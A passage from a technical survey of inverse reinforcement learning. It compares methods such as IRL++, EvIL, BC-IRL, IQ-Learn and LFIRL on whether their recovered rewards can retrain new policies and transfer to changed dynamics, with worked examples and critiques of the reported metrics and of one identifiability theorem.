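The third repair is to restart a learner from random parameters occasionally, and less often as training goes on. A restarted learner moves left again, so the discriminator must be trained against that behavior too. The algorithm therefore starts out more like a dual method and becomes a primal one by the end.

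IRL++ also replaces the classification loss with the difference between the discriminator's average outputs on the learner's states and on the expert's. New policies trained on its rewards did much better than those trained on the baseline's rewards, but they learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

To see which changes mattered, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards at the end of the IRL run. An L2 penalty discourages large values in the reward network.

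| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Plain IRL with L2 penalty | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Plain IRL with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Plain IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| IRL++ without L2 penalty | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| IRL++ without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| IRL++ without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| IRL++ with a larger reward network | 0.26 | 0.51 |

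Resets made the largest difference. With five learners, adding resets alone raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.63, close to the 0.67 of the full method. This supports the explanation based on primal and dual methods, because resets resemble retraining more than the other changes do. Using five learners without the other changes helped little. A larger network made the reward worse, so the problem was probably not a lack of capacity.

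The correlation is only a rough measure of the reward's quality, since potential shaping can lower it without changing the optimal policy. Sapora and colleagues calculated it on states that the learner visited, which may not include those a new policy visits early in training. It is also unclear whether the main experiments used the L2 penalty, because the list of settings gives it a weight of zero.

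### Evolving a potential to speed up retraining

A correct reward can still be hard to learn from. If only cell 5 has a reward, a new policy in the corridor gets no guidance until it happens to reach that cell. Potential shaping can provide this guidance without changing the optimal policies. The ideal potential is the optimal policy's value function. Shaping with it turns the reward into an advantage, much like AIRL's state-action reward. With deterministic dynamics, this advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

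The IRL game does not favor well-shaped rewards, because shaping does not affect the difference between the expert's and the learner's returns. The expert's value network could serve as the shaping potential, but it is probably accurate only in states the expert visits, and a new policy initially visits other states.

Sapora and colleagues instead search for a potential with *evolution strategies*, a method that tries random changes and moves towards those that work:

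1. Make 64 copies of the potential network and add different random noise to each one's parameters.
2. For each copy, train a new policy on the frozen IRL++ reward plus shaping from that copy.
3. Score the copy by the area under the policy's learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves sooner. The curve uses the learned reward, since the true one is hidden.
4. Move the original parameters towards the changes that scored well, and repeat.

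The full method, EvIL, runs IRL++ and then this search. Over 300 generations, the search needs 19,200 training runs, although each covers only the early part of training. It therefore uses far more simulation than it saves in one retraining run. Sapora and colleagues recommend it when simulation takes few resources and the final policy has to learn on a real robot.

EvIL's new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the plain IRL reward. Using the expert's value network as the potential helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots, so a potential that is harmless in theory can still make a reward harder to learn from.

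The evolved potential can't correct a reward whose optimal policy is wrong. Any such correction has to come from IRL++.

To test transfer, Sapora and colleagues retrained policies in two kinds of changed environment. In one, the simulator replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones. In the other, they varied the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges, and tested 10 variants of each robot. The IRL algorithm had no access to either environment. EvIL did best in both tests, followed by IRL++ and then behavioural cloning.

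Cloning is a weak baseline here because its policy was not trained in the new environment. Comparing IRL++ with the plain IRL reward would have shown how much the three repairs helped transfer. The changes were also milder than disabling two of the ant's legs, because every robot kept all its limbs.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

IRL++ still trains the reward to separate the expert from the learner. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that this objective is a problem because a maximum-entropy method can meet it by giving high rewards near the recorded trajectories and low rewards everywhere else. Such a reward gives little guidance to an agent that starts somewhere new.

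BC-IRL changes the question from which states the expert visits to whether training on the reward makes the policy act more like the expert. This is a *bilevel* problem, with one optimisation inside another. The inner step updates the policy parameters θ to increase the return under the current reward R_ψ:

θ' = θ + α · ∇_θ J(π_θ, R_ψ)

The outer step measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's:

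loss = E_expert[(π_θ'(s) − a)²]

Since θ' depends on the reward parameters ψ, the program can differentiate the loss through the policy update and adjust ψ to reduce it. The loss updates only ψ, and the policy still learns by RL.

In the fork with two doors, suppose the learner goes left half the time, the expert always goes left, and both cells have a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 1, the policy update raises the log-odds of going left by 0.25 × (R(L) − R(R)). A natural loss here is minus the log-probability of the expert's action. At this point, the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit increase in the log-odds. Raising R(L) therefore reduces the loss at a rate of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and raising R(R) increases it at the same rate, so the outer step raises R(L) and lowers R(R).

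As a shortcut, the algorithm uses one PPO update per reward update and keeps the same policy throughout, so it evaluates a reward by how much it improves the current policy, not by how well it trains a new one. In principle, the final reward could fail to penalize mistakes the policy made early in training, as GAIL's does. Szot and colleagues got similar results with more policy updates per reward update. The method also needs the expert's actions, and it cannot directly use SAC because SAC's policy update is not differentiable with respect to the reward.

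In the first test, a point moving in two dimensions has five steps to reach a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations start in the four corners and together form an X. BC-IRL learned a reward that increases steadily towards the centre from every direction, while AIRL's reward was high along the X and low elsewhere.

Szot and colleagues then trained new policies on each frozen reward, with episodes starting first in the original starting area and then between the arms of the X. The table shows the average distance from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better.

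| Method | Policy from the IRL run | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Retraining failed most clearly with guided cost learning. Its own policy reached the goal exactly, but new policies trained on its learned reward ended far away, even from the same starts. AIRL and f-IRL had trouble only with new starts. The exact maximum-entropy method computes its objective without sampling from a partly trained policy, but it still did worse than BC-IRL, which fits the argument that the objective causes the failure. However, each result comes from three runs. With new starts, the standard errors were 0.78 for AIRL and 0.62 for the exact method, so only f-IRL and guided cost learning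 were clearly worse than BC-IRL.

AIRL's reward was also more accurate than it first appeared. A new policy trained on it from the new starts for 15 million steps, instead of 5 million, ended 0.08 from the goal. The reward's maximum was close to the right place, but the low, flat areas between the arms of the X made it hard to find. This problem is closer to the poor shaping that EvIL's potential is meant to fix than to the false optimum in the corridor.

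BC-IRL had more difficulty when an obstacle blocked the direct route. Its own policy ended 0.08 from the goal, but policies retrained on its reward ended 0.62 from the goal when they began at the original starts and 0.79 when they began at new ones. The exact maximum-entropy method's distance from the new starts was 0.83, which is not meaningfully different given BC-IRL's standard error of 0.65. Szot and colleagues still say the results support the same conclusion as before.

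### Reaching goals outside the demonstrations

The larger test used Fetch, a simulated robot with a seven-joint arm that must bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The IRL algorithms received 100 demonstrations with targets in a cube 20 centimetres wide. Szot and colleagues then widened the range of starting positions and targets. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on the frozen rewards and for existing policies with no further training.

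| Width of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |
| 55 cm, without the training region | 78% | 34% | 42% | 39% |

Retraining on AIRL's reward produced a much better policy than the one from the IRL run in the 40-centimetre cube, but no better in the 55-centimetre cube. The original cube makes up only 5% of the larger cube's volume, so nearly all the targets there were new. Policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded more than twice as often there as those trained on AIRL's.

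More demonstrations from the same small region did not help AIRL. In the widest cube, it succeeded 42% of the time with five demonstrations and 38% with 100, while BC-IRL's success rate rose from 69% to 76%. But BC-IRL was sensitive to its settings. Raising the policy's learning rate tenfold cut its success rate in the original cube from 100% to 28%.

These tests changed where the agent started and what it had to reach, but not the dynamics. They are good evidence that BC-IRL's reward extends further beyond the demonstrations, but they do not show whether it would still work if a wall were moved or a leg were disabled.

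### Ignoring what differs between experts

A learned reward can also reflect experts' habits that have nothing to do with the task. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) considers a dataset that combines several experts with the same goal but different preferences. If most of them walk along the left wall, an IRL algorithm may reward being near that wall.

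Their remedy is to keep each expert's data in a separate group and add a penalty for rewards that suit some groups better than others. For a group e with loss L_e, the penalty is

penalty_e = (dL_e(w · f) / dw at w = 1)²

The number w scales the network's output f. If scaling the output up or down would improve the fit for one group, the derivative is not zero and a penalty applies.

Suppose 75% of the trajectories follow the left wall and 25% the right, and the learned reward favours the left. A stronger reward would fit the left-hand group better and a weaker one the right-hand group, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward's scale is negative for the first group (say −0.1) and positive for the second (0.3). Weighted by group size, these cancel (0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0), so ordinary training on the combined data doesn't change the scale. The penalty uses the squared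 derivatives, 0.01 and 0.09, which don't cancel, so it pushes the network towards features that work for both groups, such as distance to the door.

Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots with SAC experts. They recorded 10 trajectories per robot, adding random noise to the experts' actions on 30% of steps to vary the demonstrations. After learning a reward with SAC, they randomly changed the robot's body masses and trained a new SAC policy on the frozen reward for a million steps. The smoothness penalty in the table is a common alternative that limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes.

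| Reward | Ant | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL, smoothness penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| AIRL, invariance penalty | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| GAIL's discriminator | −746 | 328 | 1,638 | 886 | 123 |
| GAIL's discriminator, invariance penalty | 230 | 1,173 | 2,637 | 2,366 | 550 |
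| Expert | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty improved AIRL's reward on every robot, but on Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty alone provided most or all of the improvement. Many of AIRL's transfer failures on these three robots may have come from an overfitted discriminator, regardless of how the experts differed. The invariance penalty had a clearer advantage on Ant and Humanoid, although the results on Ant varied widely between runs.

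The tuning probably favours the invariance penalty. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and chose the best for each robot, but they tried more strengths for their own invariance penalty than for the smoothness penalty. They apparently chose by the true return in the changed environment, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They name the choice of strength as the method's main limitation.

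Random noise is also a poor substitute for experts with different preferences, so the robot experiments barely test the causal argument. A small grid task tests it more directly. Three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, and one route was far more common in the data. Standard maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to the recorded routes, while the penalised version learned a reward that took all three into account.

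The penalty made little difference to the generator policies during the IRL runs, so comparing only those policies would have missed its effect on the rewards. But Ovinnikov and colleagues do not report retraining in the unchanged environment. AIRL's scores of −3 on Walker and 78 on Hopper could therefore mean that its rewards failed to transfer, or that they were already useless for training a new policy before the masses changed.

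Other changes gave less consistent results. When the ant's joint ranges changed instead of its body masses, it scored only 156 with the invariance penalty, compared with −19 for plain AIRL. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) also tests its rewards under new dynamics, and *ConTraIRL* (2026) retrains simulated robots on unseen combinations of dynamics and goals, a harder test than changing either alone.

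## IQ-Learn: reading a reward out of a value function

IRL++ and BC-IRL both keep a reward network and a policy, and change how the two train together. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, dropped the reward network. Their algorithm learns a soft Q-function from the demonstrations and computes the reward from it afterwards:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s')]

This is the first equation of the maximum-entropy model, rearranged.

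### Solving for the policy in advance

IQ-Learn starts from the same game as GAIL:

max over r, min over π:  E_expert[r] − E_policy[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Here ψ is a penalty that stops the reward from growing without limit. Garg and colleagues avoid the usual alternation between the two players in three steps:

1. They search over Q instead of r. For any given policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, so the search loses nothing.
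2. For any Q, the maximum-entropy model already gives the best policy, exp(Q − V), where V comes from a sum over the actions.
3. That policy's return plus its entropy equals V at the starting state, because the later values cancel along the trajectory.

Substituting these into the game leaves one function to maximise:

J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')]] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r)

The factor 1 − γ appears because the averages use visit frequencies that sum to 1. J is concave in Q, so in a small environment, gradient ascent on a table of Q-values finds J's single maximum.

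The shortcut is exact only when the program can sum over all actions. When the actions are continuous, such as the forces a robot applies, the sum becomes an integral. IQ-Learn then uses SAC to train a separate policy network that approximates exp(Q − V), so it still alternates between updating the Q network and the policy network.

The penalty does more than keep the numbers small. Over the expert's visits, V(s) − γV(s') averages (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)], so J can also be written as

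J(Q) = E_expert[log π(a | s)] − ψ(r)

Without ψ, this is the objective of behavioural cloning, and every shaped version of the reward would fit equally well. In the robot and Atari experiments, ψ is the average squared reward divided by 4α. In the theory, the average is taken over the expert's data, but on the robots Garg and colleagues added the learner's data to make training more stable. A weak penalty of this kind picks the reward with the smallest average square among those that explain the expert's behaviour, which may not be the true reward.

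### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B. The left button always leads to A and the right button to B. Each step earns 1 if it begins in B and 0 if it begins in A, and γ = 0.9. The soft values are V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41, and the expert presses the right button 71% of the time in both rooms.

| Room and button | Q | V(next room) | Q − 0.9 · V(next room) | Smallest reward with the same expert |
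|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 11.17 | 12.41 | 0 | −0.67 |
| A, right | 12.07 | 13.41 | 0 | −0.17 |
| B, left | 12.17 | 12.41 | 1 | −0.22 |
| B, right | 13.07 | 13.41 | 1 | 0.27 |

With the right Q-function, the formula returns the true reward. But the demonstrations show only that the expert presses the right button 71% of the time, which fixes the difference between the two Q-values in each room but not their level. The last column gives the reward that a weak squared penalty would select, given unlimited data and episodes that start in B 71% of the time. This reward gives about half the credit for B to being there and half to pressing the button that leads there. The split does no harm in these rooms, because a new policy trained on this reward also presses the right button 71% of the time.

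### What the correlation of 0.99 measures

IQ-Learn imitates very well. Trained on a single demonstration from a SAC expert on the simulated humanoid, its policy scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. To test the recovered rewards, Garg and colleagues summed them over whole Hopper episodes and correlated the totals with the true returns. With 10 demonstrations, the correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a simpler method that runs RL with a reward of 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for the learner's. They conclude that IQ-Learn's rewards are almost linear in the true ones and suitable for IRL.

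IQ-Learn does not specify which policies produced the scored episodes, which matters because episode length alone can produce a high correlation with true returns. A standard Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to have higher returns under almost any positive reward. Suppose five episodes last 100, 300, 500, 800 and 1,000 steps, with true returns of 200, 900, 1,250, 2,800 and 3,500. A constant reward of 1 per step gives totals equal to the lengths, which correlate with the true returns at 0.99.

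GAIL's 0.90 is surprisingly high, because its discriminator should end up carrying no information about the reward. Episode length could explain it. Once GAIL matches the expert, its formula gives a reward of 0.69 at every step, so an episode's total depends only on its length. Or the discriminator may not have fully reached that point, so its output still varied between transitions. In either case, 0.90 is poor evidence that a new policy could learn to hop from GAIL's reward, and the gap between 0.90 and 0.99 is hard to interpret. SQIL's lower figure may have a separate cause. Garg and colleagues point out that SQIL can label the same transition 1 or 0 depending on whether it came from the expert or the learner, which can make training unstable near the end.

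IQ-Learn's correlations on other tasks fit this suspicion. On Cartpole the correlation was also 0.99, but the true reward there is 1 for every step, so the true return is the episode's length. On Half-Cheetah, where episodes never end early, the correlation was 0.86. That is better evidence than the 0.99 on Hopper, but a mixture of good and bad policies could still raise the figure, because any reward that separates beginners from experts would correlate well with the true one. The correlation was 0.92 on LunarLander and only 0.67 on Pong, where the policy scored 19 points and the expert scored 21.

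Correlating returns has the further flaw that shaping can distort it when starting states vary, as Gleave and colleagues showed.

Garg and colleagues compared a tabular version of IQ-Learn with Ziebart's maximum-entropy IRL in a small grid, which avoids the problem of episode length. The two reward maps look very similar, and IQ-Learn was more than three times faster because it skips one of the older method's two passes through the environment. But the paper reports no numerical error, and two algorithms built on the same model of the expert can agree on a reward that differs from the true one.

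### Carrying the reward into new dynamics

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be reused elsewhere. In the two-room example, if the buttons were rewired so that left led to B and right led to A, a policy trained on the true reward would now press left 71% of the time.

IQ-Learn computes the reward for each transition as Q(s, a) − γV(s'), where s' is the state that actually follows. Pressing right in A now leads back to A, so the formula gives 12.07 − 0.9 × 12.41 = 0.90. Pressing left gives 11.17 − 0.9 × 13.41 = −0.90. The true reward for both is 0. The results are wrong because each stored Q-value still includes the value of the room the button used to lead to, while the formula subtracts the value of the room it leads to now.

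This goes wrong for every Q-function that fits the expert, even the correct one. Since Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s), the formula is equal to

log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s')

which is log π with potential shaping. A new policy trained on this reward therefore copies the expert's button presses, as with state-action AIRL at the fork with two doors. It presses right 71% of the time and heads for B only 29% of the time.

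A better option is to average over next states under the old dynamics and store the result as a fixed reward for each state and action. Garg and colleagues suggest learning such a reward model as future work. With the true Q-function, the stored reward would transfer perfectly in this example. With the smallest reward from the table, a retrained policy would head for B 48% of the time, which is better than copying but well below 71%.

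IQ-Learn also has a state-only version, which doesn't need the expert's actions. In a point maze, it learned a reward that is high on every side of the target. This reward might transfer better, but Garg and colleagues did not move the wall and retrain.

The IQ-Learn paper's tests of "distribution shift" change the starting states or the goals, but not the dynamics. In LunarLander, the spacecraft started in the top-left corner instead of the middle, and IQ-Learn averaged 250 with 10 demonstrations from the usual start. On a reaching task with random targets, it scored 926 with 50 demonstrations, against about 990 for the expert and 440 for GAIL. In both cases, IQ-Learn trained its policy in the altered setting using the demonstrations. Neither test involved training a new policy on a frozen reward, so both are tests of imitation.

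### IQ-MPC: the same formula inside a world model

*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) combined IQ-Learn's objective with a learned dynamics model. The method, IQ-MPC, converts each state into 512 numbers and predicts how they change with each action. To choose an action, it simulates many short action sequences, computes the rewards along each from the Q-function, and adds the value of the final state.

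Li and colleagues took demonstrations from agents trained with TD-MPC2, an RL algorithm that also plans with a learned model. They used 100 trajectories of 500 steps for each of the four tasks below, and compared the recovered rewards with the true ones.

| Task | IQ-MPC | IQ-Learn with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped Run | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Walker Run | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Hopper Hop | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.87 | 0.79 |

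IQ-Learn's correlation on a hopping robot is 0.49 here, far below the original 0.99. This is not a failed replication, because the two hopping tasks come from different benchmark suites and have different reward functions. Still, the correlations here appear to compare individual steps, so episode length cannot raise them.

Li and colleagues don't say which trajectories they used for the table. For a separate plot of Cheetah Run, they used five trajectories from the trained IQ-MPC agent, so the plot gives little evidence about the recovered rewards in states an untrained policy would visit. Even on these trajectories, the recovered rewards were most scattered where the true reward was high.

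The agent's good planning does not count as a retraining test either. When the planner adds up Q(s, a) − γV(s') along a sequence and then adds the final value, the intermediate values combine into terms of the form Q − V. The planner therefore ranks sequences by the soft advantage the agent learned along with its policy, so good planning would not reveal a bad choice among the shaped rewards.

The method also brings back some of the instability IQ-Learn was meant to remove. Li and colleagues found that the Q-function sometimes became so good at separating the expert from the learner that the policy stopped learning, which can also happen with a discriminator. A penalty on the Q-function's gradients raised the success rate on a cube-picking task from 51% to 79%.

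### Recovering the reward without a loop, then retraining

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces LFIRL, which recovers the Q-function without training a learner. It is the first of these methods whose developers tested the recovered reward by retraining.

LFIRL first trains a *diffusion policy* on the demonstrations. This is a network that produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. In learning to do this, the network also learns the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to a, which shows how to change an action slightly to make it more typical of the expert. Since log π = Q − V and V doesn't depend on the action, this is also the gradient of Q. LFIRL fits a Q-network to these gradients, with an extra term that keeps Q higher for the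 expert's actions than for slightly altered ones.

Gradients do not determine the level of Q in each state. Chen and colleagues prove that, even with perfect data, their Q-function is correct only up to an unknown offset b(s). Adding b to both Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γE[b(s')], which is potential shaping. They choose the offset much as IQ-Learn does, by making the squared rewards small, and also require terminal states to have a value of zero. They then train an explicit reward network on Q(s, a) − γV(s'). They train each network once, and the procedure took about a third to three-fifths of the fastest baseline's time.

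To test the result, they trained a SAC policy on the learned reward in the original environment. The dynamics stay the same, so this is retraining rather than transfer. The table compares success rates in three point mazes with correlations between learned and true rewards on individual state-action pairs.

| Maze | Correlation, IQ-Learn | Correlation, AIRL | Correlation, LFIRL | Success after retraining, LFIRL |
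|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMaze | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Large | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 31% |

LFIRL's reward has its highest correlation in the large maze, where retraining succeeds least often. Larger mazes are probably harder for SAC whatever the reward, and only a run on the true reward in the same maze could separate this effect from flaws in the learned reward. Even so, a correlation of 0.84 is not enough to conclude that a reward is ready to use.

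In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has four household tasks to finish. Chen and colleagues measured the average number of tasks the retrained policy completed, and they describe LFIRL as best or close to best in most of their settings. LFIRL's correlation in Franka Kitchen was 0.67, compared with 0.34 for IQ-Learn.

These results also depend on the settings. Halving the required gap between the expert's actions and the altered ones cut success in UMaze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut success to 61%. Leaving out the offset worsened results on every kind of task. In theory, an offset that is zero at the end of an episode shouldn't change the best policy, but Sapora and colleagues had already found that a potential can slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

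Chen and colleagues took the maze demonstrations (2,000 trajectories per maze) and the kitchen demonstrations (19 trajectories) from Minari, a public collection of datasets. They don't say who or what produced the demonstrations, so the demonstrator may not have been a policy trained on the reward used for scoring.

A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the hidden-reward protocol better. They took demonstrations from SAC experts on three simulated robots and reported returns of 285 on Swimmer, 4,933 on Walker and 3,414 on Hopper, or 83% to 90% of the experts' returns. LFIRL doesn't output a policy, so these returns presumably come from new policies trained on its rewards. Survival bias could account for roughly 1,000 of the Hopper return, so the robot must also have learned to move forwards from the reward.

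## Learning from several environments or several skill levels

Many rewards explain the same expert's behaviour, and IQ-Learn and LFIRL choose a small one because the demonstrations give no reason to prefer another. AIRL restricts the reward to functions of the state, but in some environments several candidates remain. Demonstrations from a second environment can remove this ambiguity, while more demonstrations from the same expert don't. Researchers have also tried learning from agents that are still improving.

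### What one environment leaves open

If the buttons in the two-room IQ-Learn example are rewired so that both lead to the other room, the agent alternates between A and B whatever it does. Subtracting c from any state-only reward in room A and adding γc in room B then doesn't affect how policies rank, because the change in total reward depends only on the starting room. An agent that starts in B gains γc, then loses c one step later, which is worth γc after discounting, so the changes cancel. An agent that starts in A loses c overall. This is potential shaping with Φ(A) = c and Φ(B) = 0. Because the current room determines the next one, the shaping term depends only on the current room, and a state-only reward can include it.

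The change matters in a new environment where the agent may stay in B. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, it adds 0.9 for every step in B. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 in A and 0 in B. The best policy keeps alternating between them, which earns a return of 2.37 starting from B. The learned reward is −0.5 in A and 0.9 in B, so staying in B has a learned return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. A policy trained on this reward therefore stays in B and earns a true return of 0.

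Giving the agent in this example a real choice during training doesn't necessarily help. If each room has two chairs, and the buttons decide which chair the agent takes in the other room, the expert reveals which chair it prefers in each room. But subtracting c from the rewards of both chairs in A and adding γc to those of both chairs in B still leaves its behaviour unchanged. A grid where the agent must move at every step has the same problem, because the agent alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard.

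These environments fail the decomposability condition in AIRL's proof. In the grid, letting the agent wait on one square is enough to link the black squares to the white ones.

### A rank condition that is too weak

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the decomposability condition with one that is easier to check. Let P be the matrix whose entries give the expert's probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Let I be the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. The claimed theorem is that if γ is close to 1 and

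rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

then AIRL's state-only reward equals the true reward plus a constant, and therefore transfers to any dynamics. (The rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others.)

In the two alternating rooms, P has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so P − I has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1, as the theorem requires. But the altered reward differs from the true one by −c in A and nearly +c in B, so the difference is not constant.

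The proof goes wrong when it solves for the error in the potential. Write b for the difference between the learned and true rewards and f for the error in the potential. The two satisfy

b = (γP − I) f

The theorem requires b to be constant. The proof instead sets (γP − I) f to zero and concludes that f must be close to a constant. This assumes that the learned reward has no error, which the proof was supposed to establish. None of the theorem's stated assumptions rules out the counterexample. The version of it with chairs can satisfy the assumption of one best action in each state and still has the required rank, 3 out of 4.

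The rank of P − I depends only on where the expert can end up, and equals |S| − 1 whenever there is a single group of states that the expert eventually enters and never leaves. The rank has little to do with identifying a reward, because P averages over the expert's actions and so discards the comparisons between actions that reveal the expert's preferences.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that preserves those comparisons, taken from earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. It uses a matrix built by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. One expert identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the alternating rooms, both buttons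 have the same transition matrix, so the rank is 0, but the condition requires 1. With the chairs, the rank is 2, but the condition requires 3. In the original rooms, where left leads to A and right to B, the rank is 1 and the condition holds.

### The random-matrix argument

Nobody can write down P for a simulated ant, so the 2024 paper treats it as random, drawing every entry from an exponential distribution and dividing each row by its sum. In a large environment, each entry is then around 1/|S|, and P − I behaves much like −I in nearly every direction. The paper measures this with singular values, which describe how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

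They prove that exactly one singular value of P − I is zero and that, with high probability, the others are within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1, or about 0.14 for 2,500 states. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. They also set some entries to zero to represent walls, and the singular values moved further from 1 as the walls widened.

The rank condition probably holds in most large environments, but it is too weak for that to be much reassurance. Random matrices of this kind also model mazes and robots poorly, because they let almost any state follow any other in one step, whereas a robot can only reach nearby states. When transitions are random and drawn separately for each action, the stronger condition usually holds too, which fits AIRL's success in random environments with 16 states. But a chessboard grid with 2,500 squares can meet the rank condition on P and still fail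 the stronger one.

The theorem therefore does not support blaming AIRL's transfer problems on the RL algorithm alone, but the experiments with PPO-AIRL + SAC are separate evidence that the algorithm matters.

### Two experts with the same reward

State-only rewards cannot include torque penalties or other penalties on actions. Rolland and colleagues allow any state-action reward and use two experts that share a reward but act under different dynamics or with different discount factors.

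As before, the rewards that explain one expert's policy π are log π with potential shaping, one for each possible value function v:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s')]

Here λ is the weight on the entropy bonus, and v leaves one unknown number per state. A second expert gives a second equation for the same r, with its own policy, dynamics and value function. Setting the two equal gives a system of linear equations in the two value functions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix with a block

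[ I − γ₁T¹_a   I − γ₂T²_a ]

for each action a has rank 2|S| − 1. The superscripts and subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two experts. The missing 1 reflects the constant that no expert can reveal.

The two rooms show why a second environment helps. In the original rooms, with γ = 0.9, the expert presses right 71% of the time. That could be because B is worth 1, because pressing right is worth 0.9, or because of a mixture of the two, such as the smallest reward that IQ-Learn's penalty would select. The table gives the share of right presses under each explanation in three settings.

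| Explanation | Original rooms, γ = 0.9 | Alternating rooms, γ = 0.9 | Original rooms, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in B is worth 1 | 71% | 50% | 62% |
| Smallest reward | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Pressing right is worth 0.9 | 71% | 71% | 71% |

In the alternating rooms, both buttons lead to the same place, so any preference between them must come from the buttons themselves. An expert that presses each button half the time there has no such preference, so its counterpart in the original rooms must be pressing right to reach B. The alternating rooms are useless on their own, but the matrix for the two environments together has rank 3, as required.

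Observing an expert that discounts future rewards more heavily in the original rooms also distinguishes the explanations, because where a button leads has less effect on that expert's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that a state-action reward can be identified from two experts with different discount factors in one environment under the same condition that allows a state-only reward to be identified from a single expert.

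Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of experts if the state includes a variable that changes by itself, like the weather or customer demand in an inventory problem. They call such a variable *exogenous*. A bonus for every rainy day, for example, doesn't affect anyone's choices because agents receive it whatever they do. This ambiguity is harmless as long as agents can't influence the variable. It could matter for a trading agent that learned a bonus for rising prices from experts whose trades were too small to affect prices, and later traded in volumes large enough to push them up.

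They suggest two ways to address this. One is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, since fewer features are easier to identify. The other is to stop looking for the exact reward and check only whether a reward that explains both experts also trains an optimal policy in a particular third environment.

### Environments can be different but not different enough

The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of both experts' policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, a learned reward can only make the experts approximately optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the rank condition holds but the learned reward is the opposite of the true one.

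Their example also has two states, which can again be rooms A and B, with a true reward of 1 in B and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the agent is in A at the next step with probability 0.75, whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that pressing one button in room A raises it by a small amount β. The two environments meet the rank condition for any β above zero.

If the algorithm returns a reward of −1 in B, the first expert is optimal under that reward because its actions have no effect, and the second is almost optimal because its actions have very little effect. With β = 0.01, the second expert would press the special button in A about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% of the time under the opposite reward. The gap between those two figures would reach two standard errors after roughly 50,000 presses.

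Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that a policy trained on this reward in a new environment loses about 4.81 in return, including the entropy bonus. That figure matches an environment where the agent can stay in A for as long as it likes but can never leave B. The best achievable value there is about 16.2. (The formula printed in the paper describes a different environment, in which the loss would be only about 1.1.)

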